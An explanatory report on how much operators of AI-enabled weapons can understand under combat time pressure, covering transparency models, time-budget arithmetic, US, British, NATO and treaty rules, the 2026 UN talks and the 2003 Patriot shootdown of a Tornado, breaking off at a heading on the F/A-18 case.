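# Transparency and documentation of AI-enabled weapons for operators under combat time pressure

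## What must a weapon operator understand, and how much time is there?

In AI-enabled weapons and their supporting software, a computer does part of the work of finding, choosing or striking a target. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that states negotiating about such weapons at the United Nations broadly agree that people must keep some control over them, however much the machine does alone. To exercise that control, a person who approves, stops or corrects an attack needs to know what the machine has found, what it is about to do and where it tends to go wrong. In many engagements, that person has only seconds to find out.

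Transparency and documentation can supply that knowledge. Transparency is how well a person can see what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Documentation is the written record, including manuals, of how engineers built and tested the system, what it can do, and where it fails.

On 4 September 2026 the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons adopted a report by consensus. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the report's safeguards rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "in different circumstances can be understood". He did not say who must understand them, how well or how quickly, and the answers differ a good deal from one kind of system to another.

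### Three kinds of system

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). This includes both weapons that an operator can override and weapons that nobody can override. The operator is the person who runs or supervises the weapon or software during an engagement. People routinely confuse the terms "autonomous", "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out, so it helps to start with real examples.

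Air defences are the oldest and most widespread case. *Meaning-less human control*, by Bode and Watts, reports that an estimated 89 states operate them and catalogues automation in 28 such systems. Many work under supervisory control, in which the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Most US warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles that have got past the ship's other defences. According to *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, which Watts submitted to the British Parliament, once a crew has switched the Phalanx to automatic mode, it detects, tracks and engages incoming missiles without immediate human supervision, and it can reportedly track six at once. The risk to bystanders is small on the open sea, but Defense One (2025) reports that similar autonomy is now entering defences against drones on land, where more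 people and aircraft are likely to be nearby. Hawley (2017) draws on first-hand experience with Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, having led the Army's effort to keep its operators vigilant after Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

A different group of weapons finds its own target after launch. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, list Israel's Harpy, which homes on enemy radars, the Brimstone anti-tank missile, and an American anti-ship missile that can pick out a particular vessel in a group. People choose the type of target and the conditions of launch, and the weapon makes the final selection. Ukrainian firms sell a related module for drones, which completes the attack if jamming cuts the radio link to the pilot. With all of these weapons, the operator must gain most of their understanding before launch. If a weapon cannot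 finish its engagement within the time and area its commander intended, the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires it to break off or obtain further input from the operator. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot obtain that input, so under this rule it would have to break off.

Wood and colleagues discuss the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose image-recognition algorithm was trained on more than 800,000 frames. They calculate that these frames would make up between about four and nine hours of video, and they doubt that this is enough. The conversion is a bit unfair, since the developers presumably chose varied still images over consecutive ones, but they are right to question the training data. Before launching the missile, an operator would benefit a lot from knowing which vehicles the frames showed, in what weather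 and from what angle, and almost not at all from knowing how many frames there were.

Target-proposal software finds, ranks or recommends targets for people to approve, but does not fire on them. Wood and colleagues, drawing on press interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, describe Israel's Lavender as giving each person in a database a risk score based on phone and messaging patterns, social-media connections and frequent changes of address, then ranking people by score. A companion system, Gospel, uses drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data to propose buildings, tunnels and other structures as targets. Israel maintains that a human operator approves every strike. Puscas points out that a system that identifies a target and leaves the decision to an operator is not autonomous as such. That is correct by definition, but the distinction then depends entirely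 on what the approving person knows. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) calls selecting the target without human intervention the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon, and a reviewer who approves whatever the software ranks highest has still handed over most of that selection.

### Approve, veto, or no way to intervene

The same operator at the same screen can have quite different powers over an attack. Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* sets out five levels of control, from a human who deliberates before starting any attack to a program that attacks with no human involvement. For working out what an operator needs to know, these reduce to three modes. In approval mode, the weapon does not attack until a person agrees. In veto mode, the attack goes ahead unless a person stops it in the time allowed. In the third mode, no person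 can intervene once the weapon is active. Much of the literature calls these human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) quotes definitions in which an operator on the loop can override the weapon, while an out-of-the-loop weapon delivers force "without any human input or interaction".

The modes differ most when the operator is undecided. If time runs out before the operator decides, the weapon does not fire in approval mode but does fire in veto mode. Missing information can therefore lead to opposite errors. A ship's crew that cannot make sense of its display may be hit by a real missile in approval mode or shoot down an airliner in veto mode.

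Sharkey, who chairs a group of scholars that campaigns for limits on robotic weapons, accepts only the slower forms of control. He rejects letting operators simply approve a target the machine has chosen because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice and neglect evidence against it. He cites an experiment by Mary Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators who merely approved the computer's recommendation became significantly less accurate when the recommendation was wrong. He offers less evidence against vetoes, combining general findings about hurried thinking (people suppress doubt and ignore evidence that is missing) with one example from combat.

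Sharkey's conditions are hard to apply when attacks arrive faster than anyone can deliberate. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive, since replaced, allowed human-supervised weapons to select and engage targets, except people, in local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". If a cruise missile is a mile from a ship, requiring full deliberation leaves the ship with no defence at that range. The conditions make much more sense for a strike on a building, where the attacker chooses the time. The time available therefore partly determines the control mode, and a standard of understanding that suits one mode may be impossible to meet in another.

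### Where the information sits

What anyone knows about a weapon is spread over four places, and different people read each of them at different times.

Engineering and test records describe the design, the data used to train any machine-learning component, the conditions of each trial and the errors found. Engineers write them and are their main readers. A legal adviser judging whether a weapon is lawful to use needs at least a summary, as does a commander deciding where to deploy it. In civilian machine learning, that summary is often a model card, a short standard document that gives a model's purpose, test results and known limits. An operator will not read the test records during an engagement.

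Operators and commanders learn a selection of this material from manuals and training, over weeks or months outside combat. Puscas treats this stage as fundamental. She argues that before using an autonomous weapon, a person needs a good mental model of it: how much it does by itself, how it behaves when working properly, what its range of behaviour is, and how it may change over time if it relies on machine learning.

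The live display is the only one of the four that an operator can consult during combat, and it also includes the controls. Puscas says it should let the operator observe the system's status, predict its behaviour and direct it. She also warns against reading the common demand for "clear" displays as a demand for simple ones, since many specialists think a simplified screen only hides the system's complexity from the operator.

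Logs record what the sensors detected, what the software computed and what the operator pressed. Investigators read them after an accident, and engineers read them to fix faults. Both read them too late to affect the engagement recorded, so logs can help only in later engagements.

A test finding helps an operator only if someone passes it on through the manual, training or display. Suppose trials show that a classifier confuses low-flying helicopters with cruise missiles over water. The test report covers this in a table and two pages of analysis. The manual might give it a sentence, training an exercise, and the display an amber mark next to any slow, low track over the sea. Each step cuts the reading time but loses detail, and the finding can be left out at any of them, so even an accurate and complete test report may be of no use to the crew.

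### Seeing into a machine

Researchers use "transparent" in two nearly opposite senses (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*). It can describe a machine the operator stops noticing, so that someone steering a remote robot feels present where the robot is, or a machine whose workings the operator can see. Supervising a weapon requires the second kind of transparency. An explanation is narrower than transparency because it is a stated or displayed reason for one particular output. A screen that shows a gun's mode, ammunition and next target provides some transparency, but it does not explain why that target is next.

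This kind of transparency is meant to support situation awareness, a concept from the engineer Mica Endsley. She divides it into perceiving what is around you, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In Puscas's example, a tactical commander perceives the location and type of enemy aircraft, comprehends how their appearance affects his objectives, and projects from their movements where they will attack. An operator with an automated weapon has to do this for both the battle and the weapon itself.

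Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, adapted Endsley's scheme to the machine. Theirs has become a common model in the field, and eight of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed used it. It sorts what an interface can show into three levels:

- Level 1 covers what the system intends: its current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
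- Level 2 covers why: the reasoning behind the action and the constraints the system took into account.
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen: the predicted result, the likelihood of success, and the uncertainty in those predictions.

On an imaginary air-defence screen, level 1 might read "engage track 14, one missile". Level 2 might add "classed as anti-ship missile: speed, altitude, no friendly reply", and level 3 "intercept in 20 seconds, 80 percent chance of a kill".

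Endsley's levels build on one another, whereas Chen and colleagues treat theirs as separate aspects, any of which an interface may leave out. They suggest that levels 1 and 3 may be enough for a sufficiently informed decision when time is short. Omitting level 2 could save seconds, but they offer this as an example, without experimental support, and for weapons it leaves out what may matter most. If the software has mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile, the proposed shot will still look normal and the predicted intercept may be accurate. Only level 2, which gives the software's reasons, could expose the mistake, for example by showing that the classification rests on speed alone. Leaving out those reasons is therefore reasonable when the danger is that the weapon will miss, but not when the danger is that it will hit the wrong target.

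Chen and colleagues expect an operator's workload to rise with the amount of information on the screen, because there is more to process. They propose to partly offset this by having the machine do calculations, such as the chance of success, and by showing information graphically, for instance through the size or opacity of an icon instead of a line of text.

They also say explicitly that transparency should not simply raise trust. Seeing more of an unreliable system ought to make people trust it less. Operators should accept the machine's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, and measuring this takes two rates. The hit rate is the share of right advice that operators accept, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that they reject. Suppose a system is right 95 times in 100 and its operator approves everything without looking. The operator makes the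 right call 95 percent of the time and has a perfect hit rate, but provides no safeguard because the correct rejection rate is zero. Automation bias pushes people toward this pattern. It can also lead them to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

### The time budget

How much of this can anyone take in? For a weapon defending against something that is flying toward it, arithmetic sets a ceiling. The time budget is what remains for human judgement once detection, tracking and launch have taken their share:

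**time budget = (detection range − last useful launch range) ÷ target speed − tracking and launch time**

In a hypothetical example, radar detects a missile 25 km away, flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound. The defenders must launch before it comes within 10 km, and it covers those 15 km in 50 seconds. Tracking and launch take 15 seconds, which leaves 35 for the operator. At an assumed 240 words a minute, the operator could read about 140 words in that time. A 2,000-word document would take over eight minutes.

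The last useful launch range deserves a closer look, because it moves. Suppose the defenders want to hit the missile no closer than 8 km away, so that they have time for another shot if they miss, and their interceptor averages 1,200 metres per second. While the interceptor flies out, the target keeps coming, so the launch has to happen earlier:

**last useful launch range = closest acceptable intercept × (1 + target speed ÷ interceptor speed)**

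With the figures above, this gives a last launch range of 8 × 1.25, or 10 km. If the target's speed doubles to 600 metres per second, the missile crosses each kilometre in half the time, and the last launch range moves out to 12 km. The 35 seconds shrink to less than seven, enough for 27 words. Because target speed enters the calculation twice, faster missiles shorten the operator's time proportionally much more than they shorten the engagement as a whole.

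Better radar on the ship would not give the crew enough time to read the whole 2,000-word document. If they detected the original missile at 50 km, they would have just under two minutes, still only enough to read a quarter of the document. To read all of it, they would need to detect the missile about 165 km away. A ship's own radar cannot do that against a missile skimming the waves, because the curve of the Earth hides it until it is a few tens of kilometres away.

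Even these figures are optimistic. They apply only if the operator is already looking at the right part of the screen, has no task but reading, and faces one missile at a time. If six arrive together, 35 seconds leaves less than six seconds for each. Long, quiet watches add to the difficulty. One specialist told Puscas that command centres are often quiet until something suddenly happens, and that it is then hard to make sense of the situation "no matter how good the interface is".

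During fighting in the Red Sea, Houthi forces in Yemen fired anti-ship ballistic missiles that travel at about 3,000 miles an hour. In Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, said his crew could see one coming one to two minutes out, and that he then had 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do. That is between 8 and 25 percent of the warning time, enough to read 36 to 60 words. Crews may have to decide which weapon to use as well as whether to shoot, according to CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*.

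In early 2024 another destroyer, USS Gravely, came closer to disaster. Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* reports that the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed a cruise missile about a mile away, and that a retired Navy captain estimated the missile was about four seconds from impact. At the speed he gave, 600 miles an hour, a missile covers a mile in six seconds, and the gun probably fired for two or three seconds. The ship's longer-range defensive missiles engage at eight miles or more, which is at least 48 seconds before impact at the same speed.

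| Situation | Time | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in gun against a cruise missile about 1 mile away | about 4 seconds | time to impact when the gun destroyed the missile | Lendon |
| Destroyer captain facing an anti-ship ballistic missile | 9–15 seconds | time to decide on a response | Rev |
| Defensive missile against a cruise missile 8 miles away | about 48 seconds | time to impact, calculated from reported range and speed | Lendon |
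| Ship that has detected a Houthi reconnaissance drone | 5–10 minutes | warning before the attack that often followed | Rev |
| Planned strike | no fixed figure | the attacker chooses the moment and should allow enough time to deliberate | Sharkey |

The rows measure somewhat different things, and the times to impact overstate how long a person has, since the defenders' own weapon needs part of that time. The row for reconnaissance drones is the most relevant to documentation because it leaves the crew time to consult it. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded the carrier group in the area, said that his ships would detect a drone and then come under missile attack 5 or 10 minutes later. In that time the crew could read between 1,200 and 2,400 words, but it would be better to run through a one-page checklist of the defence system's known weak points and confirm which mode it is in. They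 can do this before they know which track will turn out to be the missile.

The formula does not apply to target-proposal software when the target is a building, because the building is not approaching the reviewer. The organisation limits review time instead, through the number of proposals its software produces, the number of reviewers it has, and the number of approved targets the commander wants by morning. A reviewer who must clear 60 proposals in an hour has one minute for each, even if all the buildings will still be there next week.

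## What do law and military rules require operators to be told?

The main treaties and military policies on AI-enabled weapons set no minimum time for studying a proposed target and no test of whether the person approving it understands the software. They do require people to understand these systems, sometimes in strong terms, but they mostly leave each military to decide who must understand them and how well.

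### The American directive

The United States has one of the most detailed public rules, Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense first issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2023 revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires the interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be "readily understandable to trained operators", give "transparent feedback on system status", and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

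The 2012 text was almost the same, except that the Department of Defense then required "traceable" feedback. The 2023 revision also added an example of an understandable interface, one that shows which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. This is an improvement because the most important thing for an operator to understand is whether the weapon is waiting for approval or about to fire by itself.

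Chen and colleagues describe three levels of transparency, and these duties clearly require only the first, which covers the system's state and its next action. The interface rules do not require the screen to show why the software classified a track as hostile, or with what confidence. A screen that displayed "engage track 14, one missile" and had an obvious off switch would arguably comply even if track 14 were an airliner.

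A separate clause comes closer to requiring reasons. Where appropriate, designers must use technology and data that the right staff can inspect and audit, and that are "explainable by relevant personnel". In an annotated copy of the directive from CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre notes that this language is new and that deep neural networks often have trouble meeting it. But the clause is met if somebody on the staff can explain the technology, so the system itself need not provide an explanation. The relevant personnel could also be engineers at a test range, so a programme could comply with a thorough file and a knowledgeable engineer, and the crew might never see either.

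The same problem affects "traceable", one of five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 and reprinted in the directive. The principle calls for "relevant personnel" to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology and how engineers developed it, with the help of auditable data sources and documentation.

The training rules are much better for operators because they mention operators explicitly. Each military service must certify that it has trained operators in the system's capabilities. It must also review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy" in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. Operators can therefore learn about the system before combat, when they have time. But the certification covers only the training, so a service could truthfully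 certify a course even if half the students had forgotten the material.

Before the military fields a new autonomous weapon, three senior officials must verify that its interface and training "have been demonstrated to allow" appropriate human judgement. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from this review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and target objects, not people. They must still meet the interface and training rules, but they are checked through the ordinary purchasing process. The weapons that leave their operators the least time can therefore skip the most senior review. That is reasonable for a gun like the Phalanx, which has been used at sea for decades, but a new anti-drone weapon near a town could qualify for the same exemption, even with an unfamiliar machine-learning classifier. The deputy secretary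 can also waive the review for other weapons in cases of "urgent military need".

Much of the software that proposes targets probably falls outside the directive, which does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". The directive covers software built into a weapon that points out targets to the operator, but it may not cover a separate program that ranks buildings for tomorrow's strikes. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change".

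These duties all serve a general requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for leaving ambiguities from 2012 in place. American diplomats have long defended "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, arguing that no single level of judgement suits every weapon. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the revision, similarly says in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that his team drafted it to adapt to new technologies.

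Flexible rules make sense for how long an operator should deliberate, since a destroyer captain may have only 15 seconds to decide. They make less sense for what the operator should know beforehand, because a crew can learn a weapon's known failures in a classroom.

### Revisions under way in Washington

American policy has since moved toward faster adoption. Defense One (2026) reports that "responsible AI" fell out of favour in the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy. The strategy alone does not remove the 2020 principles from the weapons rules, because the directive reprints them in full.

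A new directive could remove them. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

The memorandum requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but does not list traceability or explainability. Controllability is the closest to them, since the memorandum defines it as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it. Monitoring needs a usable display, so the interface rules could remain after a rewrite. But an operator can monitor a weapon closely without knowing why it chose its target, and may notice a mistake only after seeing the outcome. The memorandum is stronger on training, and orders a curriculum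 covering AI's capabilities and limitations. For weapons that give operators only a few seconds, training is probably more useful to keep than explainability.

The directive's 2023 text explicitly covers weapons that can attack without an operator approving each attack, and sets out how officials may authorise their development and fielding. A defence official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities, which is wrong if "in the loop" has its usual meaning of approving each attack.

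*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes firmer duties that the Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed. Under the committee's draft, weapons would have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

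Records of selection logic would preserve the reasons that the directive's interface rules omit, but operators would normally benefit only after investigators had studied those records. The record of near misses could help crews more if instructors turned it into exercises. The draft gives the Pentagon's operational test office much of the job of checking that the weapons work as expected, but Liang notes that the department's own budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The House committee's version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon.

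### British, NATO and shared commitments

The United States also led the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding 2023 statement that more than 50 states have endorsed. NATO adopted its own principles for responsible use of AI in 2021. Britain's main document is JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, which puts into practice five principles the ministry published in 2022.

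| Text | Operative words | Who has to understand | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, on records | documentation "transparent to and auditable by" defence personnel | "relevant" personnel | political commitment |
| Political Declaration, on training | trained to "sufficiently understand" capabilities and limitations | people who use the system or approve its use | political commitment |
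| NATO principles | "appropriately understandable and transparent" | not specified | political commitment |
| British principles, applied through JSP 936 | systems and outputs "appropriately understood" | "relevant individuals" | internal policy of the ministry |

The Political Declaration calls for documentation for auditors and training for the people who use a system or approve its use. The training should also reduce the risk of automation bias. Because the declaration covers military AI in general, it applies to software that proposes targets, which the American directive may not cover.

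The British wording goes further in one respect, because it includes the system's outputs. To understand an output, an operator needs to know something about that particular recommendation, beyond how the software usually behaves. The ministry also concedes that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain fully, and allows audits of either the system or its outputs. This may be a large concession for operators, because an audit of past outputs can show how often the software was wrong but not whether its current recommendation is wrong.

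### Precautions and legal review

The law of war contains older and firmer duties, mainly in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States and Israel have not joined it, though both accept that some of its rules bind them as customary law. Two of its articles directly affect how well people must understand a weapon.

Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. When choosing weapons and methods, they must take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise civilian harm. An attack must stop if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military. The protocol counts defensive violence against an enemy as an attack, so these duties also apply to air-defence crews.

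Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States does this as a matter of policy. The Department of Defense directive requires a preliminary legal review before a new autonomous weapon enters formal development, and a complete one before the military fields it.

Neither article mentions transparency, but there is a good argument that a fully opaque weapon could breach both. If software labels a vehicle a tank, and nobody knows what the label is based on or how often such labels are wrong in these conditions, accepting the label is hardly verification. Similarly, a lawyer conducting a review cannot judge the legality of behaviour that nobody can predict. The duty to stop an attack is especially vulnerable to a bad display, because whether an error "becomes apparent"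 depends on what the operator can see. If the screen never shows evidence against the machine's choice, the error may never become apparent.

The usual reply rests on the word "feasible". When Britain joined the protocol, it defined the word as what is practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. Other states have adopted similar definitions. A captain with 15 seconds therefore has to do only what can be done in that time. The law has also never required soldiers to understand a weapon's inner workings. To use shells lawfully, a gunner needs to know where they land and how widely they scatter, but not the chemistry of the propellant. On this view, an opaque classifier with a good test record raises no more legal concern than an artillery fuse.

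The reply is right about inner workings but only partly right about time. Article 57 binds the people who plan an attack as well as the operator, and its duties cover the choice of weapon. Planners may have had months, so a military that never found out where its weapon fails cannot easily excuse the result by pointing to the crew's 15 seconds. The comparison with a fuse also depends on the weapon being used in the conditions it was tested for, so someone has to write those conditions down, and someone near the fighting has to notice when they no longer hold.

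The law is best read as requiring people to know a weapon's effects and limits in advance, but not as requiring an explanation of each output during an engagement. The "feasible" standard requires much more for a planned strike on a building than in the middle of an engagement. If a reviewer is rushed only because a commander wants more approvals, the commander created most of the time pressure.

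The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the Geneva Conventions, wants a more explicit rule. In 2021 it recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". It considers such weapons especially dangerous because their effects may be indiscriminate. The test applies to a weapon's effects, so a weapon with a neural network people can't interpret could still pass if they could reliably predict what it would hit.

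For other autonomous weapons, the Red Cross recommends a ban on targeting people, limits on target types, duration and area of use, and effective supervision with time to intervene. Such limits partly make up for poor explanations. If a radar-homing weapon can search only an empty stretch of sea for 20 minutes, its operator needs to understand far fewer ways it could go wrong.

### The UN talks

A ban like this would need a new treaty. States have been discussing one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The talks work by consensus, so any state can block a decision. In 2023 the convention's expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, give operators of these weapons "appropriate training and instructions".

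The group's September 2026 report seems to go further, since according to its chair, people must be able to understand the weapons' anticipated effects. That is close to the Red Cross's "understood" and "predicted", but the chair mentions no equivalent of "explained". On the day the group adopted the report, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the two countries' opposition had put agreement in doubt. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) calls the result heavily watered down. Løvold clearly favours a treaty, but he gives the most detailed account of what happened next.

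Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day of the convention's Review Conference in Geneva in November. A clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported finishing within one year. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and suggested that the protocol would mainly clarify or codify existing law.

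The bargaining ran through Friday night. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposed text still read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

The final decision continues the drafting until 2028 and leaves the expert group to recommend whether the result should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) both attribute the weak outcome to American and Russian opposition.

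Løvold describes a dispute about legal force and mentions no argument over predictability, traceability or explainability. The outcome still matters for operators because the mandate no longer promises any prohibitions, such as the Red Cross's proposed ban on weapons that people cannot understand. If the instrument only restates existing law, "feasible" will remain as open to interpretation as it is now.

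### Could a crew or a weapon fail the standard?

Words like "appropriate" and "sufficient" become measurable only when someone attaches a pass mark to them, and none of these texts does so for human understanding. The nearest thing to a time limit is in the American directive's glossary. An operator-supervised weapon is one designed so that operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". That implies a condition which testers could check:

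**time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until unacceptable damage**

The left side can be measured with real crews in a simulator, while the right side depends on the weapon. A burst from a Phalanx may last only two or three seconds, so a crew that starts diagnosing a mistake when the gun opens fire will usually be too late. The crew has to check for friendly aircraft before the gun fires, and preferably before switching to automatic mode. The directive does not explicitly require anyone to measure either side.

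It does, however, order officials to write "concrete, testable requirements" for applying the Pentagon's AI principles, one of which is that AI be "traceable". Those requirements could include a comprehension test. For example, a crew might face 50 simulated engagements, ten of them with a wrong classification, and have to reject at least eight of the ten within the time combat would allow. The crew would also have to approve a minimum share of the correctly classified engagements, or it could pass by rejecting everything.

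Ten wrong classifications are too few for a reliable result. If each case is independent, a crew that catches only half of all errors would pass about one time in 18, while a crew that catches 80 percent would fail about a third of the time. A fair test needs many more cases, which makes it expensive to repeat for every crew and software version. Proposals to certify systems before purchase would at least allow some of that work to be done earlier, when there is less time pressure.

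A universal minimum review time would be a worse standard. A one-minute minimum would have ruled out most of the Red Sea engagements, and could be far too short for a strike on an apartment building. Militaries could set different minimums for different uses, with none for intercepting a missile about to hit a ship and a substantial one for a planned strike. Even then, a long review might not catch the error if the reviewer is looking at a clear picture of the wrong building.

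## What went wrong when air-defence crews lacked the right information?

Militaries have used automated air defences in combat for decades, and several of their worst mistakes led to detailed investigations. Investigators could compare what each crew believed with what the machine had recorded and what other people already knew, so these cases are some of the best evidence on what operators need. The evidence is skewed towards failures, though, because nobody investigates when a crew with a poor display makes the right decision.

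American Patriot units made 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. That is an error rate of 18 percent, although with so few engagements the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 percent.

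The figure measures how often a Patriot shot was wrong, which is very different from how often Patriot misread a friendly aircraft. In a hypothetical example, 20,000 friendly flights pass a battery's radar, and the software mistakes one in 10,000 for a missile. The enemy fires one real missile, which the software correctly identifies. The software has classified 99.99 percent of the friendly flights correctly, but two of the crew's three alarms were false. A crew deciding whether to fire needs to know how often alarms are false in this war, and a good overall accuracy figure can hide that.

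### Two modes, one of them borrowed

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which operators approve engagements, and an automatic mode, in which they can veto them. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls a contractor's engineer telling him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for intercepting nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Friendly aircraft were unlikely to be at that altitude. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace, and its automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement.

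The Army fielded Patriot in 1984 with written guidance against using automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to control each step of the engagement. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but Patriot hit none, and the Army became more confident in automatic mode. The original guidance was sound, but it lost influence because the war seemed to have proved it too cautious.

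### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado, the second of a pair returning from Iraq, was descending toward Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it at just under 18,000 feet. Both crew members died instantly. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

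The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar transmissions, coming directly at them. They checked the track with IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. They got no answer, so they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

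Patriot's software classified the track by comparing its flight profile and other characteristics with stored criteria. These were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado beginning its descent fitted them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The crew saw a symbol, which does not show how loosely a track fits its category.

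The software had classified the track as a missile partly because there was no IFF reply. When the crew queried the track again, they repeated part of the software's test and got the same result. The query was therefore not an independent check, though it probably looked like one.

The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure. Some such failures might not trigger a cockpit warning. The airspace rules included a procedure for aircraft without working IFF, but the Tornado's crew could follow it only if they knew about the fault. Coalition aircraft used two kinds of IFF, encrypted Mode 4 and unencrypted Mode 1, and nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the Patriot battery. The board judged that the missing codes made the accident more likely, but they may have made little difference, since a transponder without power cannot reply in any mode.

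The missing communications equipment probably mattered more. The battery's set was still on its way from the United States, so the crew talked to their battalion headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and had no data link showing the wider airspace. The Tornado was following the published speed and height for its return, and according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, the other Tornado in the pair had working IFF. On a shared air picture, the crew might have seen a friendly aircraft and an unidentified one flying together on a normal approach to a friendly base. The board thought a better picture would probably have led the crew to recognise the Tornado as friendly even without its IFF.

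Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The British board says they had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Hawley's 2007 report gives less than 10 seconds, in a passage about ballistic missiles, and The Cove gives three minutes from classification to the Tornado's destruction. These figures may well cover different parts of the engagement. The board's figure is probably the best guide to decision time, because the board had witness statements from both countries and the Tornado's data recorder.

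The board also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that waits when the target is a real anti-radiation missile may not survive. To justify that risk, the crew needed to know that friendly aircraft descending to this base could briefly look like missiles, which a trainer could have explained in a sentence. Instead, the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had concentrated on generic threats rather than Iraqi weapons or false alarms.

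### The F/A-18

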